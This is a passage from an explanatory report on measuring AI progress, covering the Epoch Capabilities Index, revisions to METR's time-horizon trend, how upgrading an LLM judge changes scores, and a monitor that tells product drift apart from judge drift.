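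The 1,324 scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, so the index depends on overlap between the benchmarks that different models took. If the models of 2023 had taken one group of benchmarks and the models of 2026 another, with no model taking benchmarks from both, the data would fit equally well whether the newer models were far better or slightly worse. Ho and colleagues therefore left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. The current rule is stricter and requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a score close to either end gives only a rough idea of a model's capability.

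Even with plenty of overlap, the scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Those two models therefore have no error bars, and the error bars of the others describe their position relative to this pair. When Epoch AI adds new results and fits the model again, the two anchors stay fixed but the other models can move, so anyone tracking the index over time should take all the values from the same fit.

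Two versions of the index can be incomparable, even with the same formula, if their data barely overlap. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code for internal use and added many private benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organization, few results connect the private data with the public data, so Anthropic's values can't be compared with Epoch AI's.

The main objection to the index is that capability isn't one thing. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this, and chose a single number because it was the simplest version to try. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images, while some Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. A company that shifted its effort from images to code could therefore rise or fall on the index depending on which benchmarks were included. Adding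 people to the scale makes the problem worse. Most people find the puzzles in ARC-AGI easy and graduate-level science questions very hard, while many models have shown the opposite pattern, and no single ranking by ability can reproduce both.

Other objections concern the data. Scores from outside sources often come from different scaffolds, so the index attributes to the model some of the effect of the software around it. For Terminal-Bench, Epoch AI's leaderboard lists only each model's best result across agents, which favors models that more teams have tried to get working well. Most models score close to zero on new benchmarks at first, and Ho and colleagues think the fit then tends to overestimate how difficult those benchmarks are.

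Every change to the suites the index combines also affects the index. In May 2026, Epoch AI was taking its Terminal-Bench scores from the 2.0 leaderboard. If it had continued the same column with scores from 2.1, the index would have treated score gains from the repairs, up to 12 points for Opus 4.6, as gains in the newer models' ability. Entering 2.1 as a separate benchmark with its own difficulty and slope avoids most of this error if enough models have scores on both versions.

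## METR's time horizon: a trend re-estimated on new tasks

A score of 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index means only "as capable as GPT-5". METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, instead rates models in hours and minutes, measuring a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. The time horizon is not how long the model itself works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

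METR's chart of horizons against release dates is one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. In 2026, METR changed the tasks, the harness and the curve-fitting code behind it.

### From pass rates to hours

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to attempt its tasks against the clock. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 1, 2 and 4 hours give 2 hours. Failed attempts don't count. If a task has no usable times, METR relies on an estimate. Each model then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and METR fits this curve to the results:

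P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. This formula is the same as the item response formula, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. But METR sets each task's difficulty in advance from the human time, while the usual method estimates it from the test-takers' results.

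In March 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. Its figures also imply that the model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 70 minutes, which makes β about 0.59. The whole curve follows from these two numbers:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

The curve is flat enough that, near the middle, doubling a task's length lowers the chance of success by only about 10 percentage points. So if the model did 10 points better on long tasks and β stayed the same, its horizon would roughly double. METR's suite at the time had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and 10 points on those is about three tasks.

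The 50% success rate applies across tasks, and a model can consistently pass some and consistently fail others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The January 2026 revision

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the original suite of 170 tasks with one of 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and updated 53 by changing the task definition, the human time, or both. That leaves 102 unchanged tasks, fewer than half of the new suite. The removed and updated tasks were mostly confusing, wrongly scored, or easy to pass by cheating. The added tasks all came from HCAST, an existing METR collection, and had passed quality checks too late for the original suite.

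The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made estimates for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times. However, only five of the 31 tasks had measured human times, and the other 26 had estimated ones. Previously, six of the 14 had measured times.

METR also moved from Vivaria, a harness it had built in 2023, to Inspect. It re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that already had them. Providers had withdrawn some of the others, and some had been far from the frontier at release. The oldest models, such as GPT-2, would have needed major changes to the scaffold.

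METR lists these changes, with horizons in minutes:

| Model | Old horizon | New horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

All but one of the new horizons lie within the old confidence intervals. The exception is the November 2023 GPT-4, whose new horizon is below the old interval's lower bound of 4.0 minutes. But the changes have a pattern, with horizons falling for the older models and rising for the newer ones.

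### Why the trend became steeper

For models released since 2023, the horizon's estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which METR describes as 20% faster progress. At the new rate, the horizon multiplies by 6.9 each year instead of 4.6.

METR fits the trend line to the logarithm of the horizon, so if every horizon had risen by 20%, the whole line would have moved up and the doubling time would have stayed the same. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the line steeper, which shortens the doubling time.

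The first and last models in the table came out about 990 days apart. With the old estimates, the horizon grew 54-fold between them, or 5.7 doublings, one every 172 days. With the new estimates, it grew 91-fold, or 6.5 doublings, one every 152 days. About four-fifths of the extra growth comes from the lower score of GPT-4, the 2023 model, on the new suite. METR's own fit uses more models and is also affected by GPT-5's 55% rise, but GPT-4's lower score still explains a good part of the faster measured progress since 2023.

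METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the new suite measures a slightly different trend. It considers the new suite better and accepts the change. The new estimate of 131 days falls within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks. METR notes that the two suites overlap substantially, so their results should have been closer than the interval suggests.

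The long-run doubling time since 2019 barely changed, from 195.8 days to 196.5. METR had no new estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it used the old ones in both fits, and the close match is therefore not independent confirmation. These early points strongly affect the slope because their dates are so far from the rest. The two GPT-4 versions sit near the middle of the date range, so lowering them bends the trend without tilting it much. METR found that the new points fit a straight line slightly less well.

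The old estimates may be good enough for this purpose. GPT-2 could only do tasks that take a person a few seconds, so the added tasks were probably too long for it, but the fit can't test that assumption.

### Separating the harness from the tasks

To find out how much the move to Inspect mattered, METR ran three models on both suites in both harnesses. These are their horizons in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
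|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

METR concludes that the harness explains a relatively small share of the changes. That looks right for o3. Switching to the new tasks raised its horizon by 23% in Vivaria and by 53% in Inspect, while moving from Vivaria to Inspect lowered it by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. The conclusion is less clear for GPT-4o. Changing only the harness lowered its horizon by 35%, as did changing only the tasks, but changing both lowered it by about 45%, so there is no single right way to divide that fall between the two causes.

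METR also compared success rates task by task on the old suite, adding two more models. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria than in Inspect, possibly because Vivaria's scaffold and prompts suited them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes in Vivaria to 164 in Inspect, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270, but METR found no significant difference in either model's success rates.

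The comparison doesn't include GPT-5 or the November 2023 GPT-4, the two models whose estimates changed most. The harness can't have caused the fall in the March 2023 GPT-4's estimate, because METR ran that model on the new tasks in Vivaria before its provider withdrew it.

### The March correction

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. The code should have chosen the h and β that made the observed results most probable. It also penalized steep curves, by maximizing

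C × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

with C set to 10. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability of the results, and the weights stop large families of similar tasks from dominating. METR raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

The penalty made every curve a little too flat. For a strong model, most tasks are shorter than its horizon, and a flatter curve through that data reaches 50% at a longer task length. If Opus 4.6's curve passes through 80% at 70 minutes, it reaches 50% at 12 hours with β at 0.59 and at 14.5 hours with β at 0.55. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than its horizon, and a flatter curve tends to put the horizon too low.

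The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones, so the trend became slightly less steep. METR could apply it to every model by refitting the stored results without running any model again, which makes it a much cleaner correction than the January revision.

### Estimates near the end of the suite

The highest horizons were still imprecise after the error was fixed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6's 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

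Part of the trouble is that the curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Models occasionally fail these, which flattens the fit. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. There were no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there was little data on long tasks to prevent this shift. METR also tried other reasonable curves, and their estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5.

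A few tasks can affect the estimate as much as the choice of curve. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving out those tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. The difference came almost entirely from the five tasks that the suite takes from RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 always passed one of them, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. METR suspects that the result just reflects the large influence of a handful of tasks. Contamination could also produce this pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them.

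The human times are noisy as well. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. With this much noise, most of the tasks that appear longest have overestimated times, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

To estimate the size of this bias, METR added noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backward to zero noise. This cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out any correction between zero and 60%. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of error than any of these choices of method.

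When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

### Longer tasks in November 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a suite with far longer tasks than before and more open-ended ones. METR found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

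Newsroom America gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months, or about 122 days. January's estimates were 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. A new figure could therefore look like an acceleration or a slowdown depending on which estimate it is compared with. Two doubling times can show a change in the pace of progress only if they cover the same period and use compatible horizons.

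The two suites are not compatible just because both measure horizons in hours. The original suite and its January replacement also shared a unit, yet GPT-4's horizon fell by more than half between them. If the true doubling time is 131 days and a new suite gives horizons 30% higher than the old one for the same model, a chart that switches suites during a year adds 0.38 of a doubling to the 2.8 real ones. The doubling time over that year then appears to be 115 days. Running the same models on both suites would reveal the jump, as it did in January.

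Kinniment and colleagues warn in their title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The time horizon covers tasks that a program can grade, most of them in software. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders assess the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

The November update also included tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

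### Two minutes and thirty minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this using 26 models' results on the 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line between log time and difficulty with a curve that could rise at any rate but never fall, and that had the same shape for every model.

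The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour is apparently not much harder for these models than one that takes a few minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

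Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the extra flexibility improved predictions. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four and predicted results in the fifth. Two versions of their method were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and for most individual models the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The methods nearly agreed for the strongest models.

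The critique therefore matters little for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon but a lot for the early part of the trend since 2023. It may also help explain why GPT-4's horizon was so unstable in January. Fitting a straight line to a curved relationship makes the point where the line crosses 50% depend on which task lengths are most common in the suite, and METR had just added 73 tasks.

*BRIDGE* (2026), which also estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from models' results, gives a more favorable picture. It found that a straight line in log human time explained 81% of the variation. The two findings are compatible because a line can fit well overall and still be wrong in the flat stretch. The suite runs from tasks of about a second to tasks of 30 hours, a span of nearly 17 doublings, and the flat stretch covers about four of them.

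Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each model an ability score that makes no reference to hours. After they stretched and shifted these scores to match METR's chart as closely as possible, the two were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996, a closer match than their own improved horizons achieved. So METR's chart seems to track ability well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth it shows.

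They do warn about extending it, because difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again there, a small gain in ability could produce a huge jump in the horizon. If it rises more steeply, real progress could look like a stall.

### Errors that mostly cancel in the trend

Later in November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to address a different concern, that METR treats each human time as exactly known. Carrying the uncertainty in those times through to the final results widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, since giving up on a task is evidence that it takes longer than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor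 of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

Errors in the horizons affect the doubling time less than the horizons themselves, partly because of arithmetic. If every estimate of how long humans take on the tasks is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, and the doubling time doesn't change. Even an error in only the first or last horizon has a limited effect over a long period. GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes and Opus 4.6's of 12 hours are 7.5 doublings apart, over about 1,060 days, or one doubling every 141 days. If METR's noise correction is right and Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours 38 minutes, the doubling time becomes 155 days, about 10% longer.

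The same error distorts the estimated doubling time more over a shorter period. Suppose horizons appear to double every four months, or three times in a year. If the last horizon in that year is too high by the same proportion and the first is accurate, the true doubling time is about 5.1 months. Claims that progress has sped up in the past year are therefore much more sensitive to this error than the long-run trend is.

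Errors that grow or shrink with task length can also distort the doubling time. ErnestScribbler points out that if METR gives its harder tasks to stronger people, the human times for those tasks are too short compared with those for easy tasks, and real progress is faster than the chart shows. The public data can't test this, so ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed. Noise in the longest human times has the opposite effect.

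## Replacing the model that grades: three judge upgrades

Unlike METR's tasks, essays and research plans are hard for a program to grade, so evaluators often use a model as the judge. When a newer version of that model comes out, many teams switch to it but keep the old prompt and pass mark.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three judge upgrades and found that each changed scores differently. One new judge was more lenient, one was stricter with weak work and more lenient with strong work, and one gave almost everything the same score. These results don't support the common assumption that newer judges are stricter and that scores should therefore dip a little after each upgrade.

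### One set of proposals, two versions of each judge

The upgrades were Alibaba's Qwen from 3.5 to 3.6, Google's Gemma from 3 to 4, and Mistral Small from 3.1 to 3.2. All six are open models, so Zhang and Yang could keep the weights fixed.

The judges scored machine learning research proposals from *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The proposals keep the hypotheses and planned experiments of papers submitted to the ICLR conference between 2022 and 2026, but omit the results. The conference reviewers' soundness scores give only a rough standard of quality, because the reviewers had read the full papers, including the results.

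Zhang and Yang used 348 proposals. Of these, 48 were anchors: 12 clean, 12 with known flaws and 24 ordinary. The other 300 formed a pool representing the proposals a real system would judge, though the main pool results for Qwen and Gemma use only 220 of them. Each judge scored the anchors three times and the pool twice, the second time to show how many proposals would change places without an upgrade.

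In other conditions, the judges also received a list of facts about the proposal or a short note on its defects. Each addition had a matching placebo, such as a defect note written for a different proposal. Zhang and Yang preregistered the study, fixing the prompts, main tests and analysis code for each stage before collecting that stage's scores.

### Shifted, reordered or bunched

They distinguish three ways in which a new judge can differ from the old one. Here are invented scores for five proposals:

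| Proposal | Old judge | Scale shifts | Order changes | Scores bunch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Average | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

When the scale shifts, the ranking stays the same, but a pass mark of 6 now lets D through. The team can calibrate by raising the mark to 7 or subtracting a point from each new score. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) reports that a grader from another model family ranked the agents identically but scored them about 11.5 points higher.

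When the new judge ranks the proposals in a different order, the average score can stay at 6 while the top proposal falls to third place. A conversion formula can't fix this, because two proposals that both got 8 from the old judge might get different scores from the new one. The team has to rescore the old proposals with the new judge or keep the old judge.

When a new judge's scores bunch together, converting them can't recover the lost differences between outputs. The team should not use that judge, or at least not with that prompt.

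The average is a poor way to tell which of these happened. It is 7 for both the shifted and the bunched scores, and it stays the same when the order changes.

Zhang and Yang describe all three with one formula for the score of a proposal x:

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) lists the judge's assessments of the proposal on criteria such as soundness and novelty, w gives the weight of each criterion, b is a constant that makes the judge more or less generous, and g turns the total into a score. A change in b shifts the scale, while a change in the balance of the weights reorders proposals. Suppose one proposal earns 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and another earns 6 for soundness and 7 for novelty. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, their totals are 6.8 and 6.3. With equal weights, they are 6.0 and 6.5, so the more novel proposal ranks higher. If g becomes flat, different totals produce the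 same score. Nobody can observe z or w directly, so the experiment can show what kind of change occurred but not which criterion gained weight.

### The results for Qwen and Gemma

In the table below, shifts are in standard deviations of the scores, with 95% confidence intervals. Separation is the gap between the average scores of the clean and flawed anchors, divided by the spread within those groups. Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs they put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. In the invented example of a changed order, three of the ten pairs swap, so τ is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

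| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on anchors | 0.31 more lenient (0.15 to 0.49) | 0.30 stricter (0.01 to 0.61) | 0.65 more lenient (0.34 to 0.96) |
| Shift on pool | 0.33 more lenient (0.24 to 0.43) | 0.11 stricter (−0.03 to 0.26) | 0.45 more lenient (0.29 to 0.62) |
| Separation | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| τ between versions, pool | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
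| Top 30% replaced | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Tied pairs | 18% | 26% | 86% |

Of the three upgrades, Qwen's comes closest to a simple shift in scores. The new version was about half a point more lenient on both the anchors and the pool. But it also reordered proposals a little more than chance would explain. On the pool, τ was 0.61 between versions, compared with about 0.7 between two passes by the same version.

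When Zhang and Yang calibrated scores by fitting a conversion to 40 or more randomly chosen pool proposals, it typically removed more than three quarters of Qwen's average shift. But even a conversion fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores moved. Calibration may therefore be good enough for charting average scores, but much less so for deciding which proposals pass.

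Gemma's average shift is uncertain outside the anchors, since the interval for the pool includes zero. The average is small because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel. The new Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of the pool that the conference reviewers had rated lowest, but 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the top third. If a team upgraded this judge while its system was improving from weak to strong work, its scores would rise much more steeply than under the old judge.

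The new Gemma also agreed with the reviewers more closely than the other five judges did. Its rank correlation with their soundness scores was 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. So the upgrade was good for starting a new series of scores, but the new model's scores couldn't simply continue the old one.

### Specific comments, identical scores

The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the pool the same score in this experiment, and nothing in the release notes would have led a team to expect that. Willison (2025), in *Mistral-Small 3.2*, called the new version a minor bump. According to its description on Ollama, a service for downloading models, it follows instructions better, repeats itself less, and should otherwise match or slightly improve on its predecessor.

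On a dashboard, this would look like the judge had become 0.45 standard deviations more lenient, similar to Qwen's shift of 0.33. Subtracting the difference would correct the average but leave nearly all the proposals tied. A repeatability check would be even more misleading. When the new Mistral scored the pool twice, its top 30% changed by only 2.7%, the least of the six judges, because the code broke the same ties the same way both times.

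If 93% of 300 proposals tie, at most 21 can score higher than the tied group, so the rule for breaking ties chooses at least 69 of the top 90. This also makes the 59% turnover hard to interpret. It is not far below the 70% that a random selection would replace on average, but the old Mistral was also erratic, replacing 38% of its own selection between two passes. Another analysis in the same paper puts turnover across the three upgrades at 34% to 52%, and its figures imply that Mistral's was 34%. The share of identical scores is much stronger evidence of the failure than the turnover.

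Zhang and Yang checked whether their software was at fault. All 252 replies they audited contained a readable score and a comment of ordinary length. The comments were specific to each proposal and shared few phrases. When Zhang and Yang asked the new Mistral to list defects without giving a score, it listed an average of 8.75 for the flawed anchors and 8.0 for the clean ones. The old version had listed more defects for the clean ones. With only 12 anchors of each type, this is weak evidence that the new version is better at finding flaws, but the model was still responding to the text.

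A judge can do this because a comment and a score are separate pieces of output. The comment has to draw on the proposal's details, but the model can favor the same score after almost any comment. Reading a sample of comments is therefore a good way to find out whether a judge understood the work, though not whether its scores carry any information.

The prompt was part of the problem. Changing the temperature made little difference, but rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reduced the share of anchors with the most common score from about 90% to between 50% and 73%. The same rewording had little effect on the spread of the old Mistral's scores. The new Mistral did fairly well on a different task, scoring 24 correct pieces of Python code and 24 with a bug. It separated the two groups almost as clearly as the old Mistral did, though it was 0.79 standard deviations more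 lenient.

Other judges' scores can flatten in the same way. With a standard prompt, GPT-5.4 approved 75% of the sound proposals in Ho and colleagues' benchmark and 35% of the unsound ones. When instructed to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, it rejected all 1,099 proposals. Milder bunching is also common. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that when judges rate single answers from 1 to 10, better answers often score above 8 and worse ones only slightly lower, with many ties.

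### Extra facts and defect notes

A new judge might score differently from the old one because it has more knowledge of the subject. If so, giving both judges the same background facts should bring their scores closer together.

The real facts helped slightly, but irrelevant placebo facts helped more. The gap between the two Qwens fell from 0.32 standard deviations to 0.24 with real facts and to 0.15 with placebo facts. For Gemma, it fell from 0.26 to 0.23 with real facts and to 0.15 with placebo facts. Zhang and Yang conclude that the judges were reacting to the presence of a list of facts in the prompt, an effect that would have been credited to the real facts if the placebos had not been tested.

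Defect notes looked promising at first for Qwen, but a preregistered repeat with Mistral found no benefit. The upgrade also made Qwen harder to mislead with placebo notes, which are defect notes taken from another proposal. When a clean proposal came with a placebo note, the old Qwen lowered its score by 0.95 points and the new one by 0.30.

Better information might still help. In these tests, a model wrote the facts and notes, and by a rough word-matching measure the facts covered only about 5% of the problems that reviewers had raised and the notes 29%. Giving judges the official answer does seem to help when a question has one. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) gave judges the official answer and a marking scheme for exam questions, and the choice of judge then explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the official answer, reliability collapsed. A research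 proposal has no official answer, which is probably one reason the choice of judge matters so much there.

### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose that a team should have both judges score a set of anchors before the new one grades anything important. This takes about 200 calls. The anchors should come from the team's own domain and include both good and bad work. The team then asks three questions in order:

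| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Have the scores bunched? | More than half share one value, or separation is below 0.30 | Withhold the new judge |
| Has the order changed? | τ between versions is lower than either version's τ with itself | Score old items again, or keep the old judge |
| Has the scale shifted? | The versions disagree on more than 10% of pass/fail decisions | Calibrate on the anchors |

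The order matters because calibration is pointless for a constant score and can do harm for a reordered one. For Gemma, every conversion fitted to anchors predicted the new scores less accurately than the unchanged old scores did.

The check for bunching uses two signs because separation alone is unreliable. Mistral's separation was 0.24, just under the limit of 0.30, but when Zhang and Yang repeatedly resampled the anchors, it fell below the limit in only 51% of the samples. Its share of identical scores was 93%, far above the 50% limit.

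They set these limits after seeing results from the three upgrades, so they tried the audit on two more pairs of hosted models. In each trial, both judges scored the 48 anchors three times, for a total of 288 calls. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 but still separated good proposals from bad ones. With a pass mark of 6, the two disagreed on 12.5% of pass/fail decisions. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than the cheaper V4 Flash, and they disagreed on 16.7%. The audit recommended calibration in both cases.

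For the GPT pair, they checked this on 220 pool proposals. The shift was 0.73, well above the anchors' 0.45, and the disagreement was 33%, which calibration reduced to 19%. Anchors can therefore understate a shift, as they did here, or overstate it, as they did for Gemma. The 12.5% was also close to the cutoff for recommending calibration. It represents six of the 48 anchors, and with four the audit would not have recommended it.

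Zhang and Yang did not test the full audit. They applied the limits for separation and for pass/fail decisions, but not the test for a changed order. On the anchors, τ was 0.85 between the GPT versions, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 between repeat runs of the same version. By the rule in the table, the team should have scored the old items again instead of calibrating. Qwen, their main example of a simple shift, would also fail this test. Almost any real change in a judge will lower τ slightly, so the rule needs a margin for changes that are too small to matter. Neither hosted judge had collapsed, so the trials showed that the audit can avoid a false alarm about bunching, but not that it can catch a new case.

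Three upgrades are enough to disprove a universal rule about strictness, but too few to show how often each kind of failure occurs. Most of the evidence also comes from one type of text, and the code experiment shows that an audit in one domain can't replace an audit in another.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) provides some independent support from essay grading. It compared five pairs of judge versions on 977 Brazilian student essays scored on a 1,000-point scale. All five changes moved the average score, and the direction varied even within one product line. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 45 points more lenient than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points stricter than Sonnet 4.5. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed the 133-point drop on average, with an error of up to about 13 points in most cases. Comparing each pair on 20 essays would usually have detected four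 of the five changes, but detecting the smallest, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

Sunkavalli also lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study. A team should therefore score its anchors with the old judge more than once while it is still available. The team can later use the same anchors for continuous monitoring.

### Judges that choose between two answers

Many evaluations ask the judge which of two answers is better instead of asking for a score. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) studied judge replacement on three sets of paired answers and one set of single answers with three possible grades. The judges were four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2.

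On the paired answers, the measure was how often each judge agreed with the reference choice. Agreement improved reliably only from the smallest Qwen3 to the 4-billion-parameter version, and only on two of the three sets. On LLMBar, which is designed to mislead judges, it rose from 46% to 62%. No MiniMax release differed reliably from the one before it.

Even so, the MiniMax releases may not be interchangeable, because two judges that each choose the reference answer 80% of the time can still disagree with each other on up to 40% of the pairs. Zhang and Yang could detect such disagreements because they compared the two versions' verdicts on each proposal directly. Choosing between two answers involves no scale that could shift, but the judge can still have other biases. Yang and colleagues found that MiniMax M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar when they swapped the order of the answers,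 compared with 32% for the smallest Qwen3 model.

Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote helped very little, because the judge tended to repeat its mistakes. For the smallest Qwen3, agreement on LLMBar rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. Yang and colleagues also tried debates between two judges and measured gains of up to 32 points. However, their software had counted unreadable first-round replies as votes for answer A and had not saved the original replies, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

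Rankings based on paired choices can also change with the judge. Han and Kim (2026) had five judges decide 4,000 comparisons that people had already voted on, then ranked the nine competing systems (*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*). The τ between a judge's ranking and the human one ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The larger and newer Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 reached only 0.67. A team that replaced Haiku 4.5 with Opus 5.5 would have moved further from the voters' ranking. That doesn't necessarily mean Opus 5.5's verdicts were worse, since the voters could be wrong.

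## A monitor that separates a worse product from a changed judge

A team can compare two judges on its anchors before an upgrade only if it knows the upgrade is coming. A hosted judge, like any hosted model, can change without notice, and companies increasingly use such judges to score live conversations all day. When the average score falls, the team must decide whether the product got worse or the judge got stricter. If it guesses wrong, it may roll back a healthy product or ignore a real fault. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a monitor that makes this decision automatically.

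### Two judges and a fixed set of anchors

The monitor combines three streams of scores:

1. A cheap judge scores every conversation on several rubrics, such as helpfulness and correctness.
2. A more expensive, strong judge scores a random sample, 30% in Li's main tests.
3. After every fifth conversation, the current strong judge re-scores one anchor, drawn at random from 200 saved answers that people graded before monitoring began.

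The monitor uses the strong judge's scores on a sample of answers to correct the cheap judge's errors. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the strong judge scores 30% of answers, and the cheap judge gives 0.8 to answers that the strong judge would give 0.5. The monitor counts each unsampled answer as 0.8. For each sampled answer, it divides the correction of −0.3 by the sampling rate of 0.3 and adds the result to 0.8, which gives 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2. The average is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × (−0.2) = 0.5, the strong judge's score. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) shows how to build this kind of correction into a test that runs continuously.

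The main monitor tests whether the average score for each combination of rubric and topic has fallen more than 0.05 below its healthy level. The split by topic matters because a drop in one topic can disappear in the overall average. When Li made only the creative writing answers mildly less helpful, a version of the monitor that ignored topics missed the drop in every simulation.

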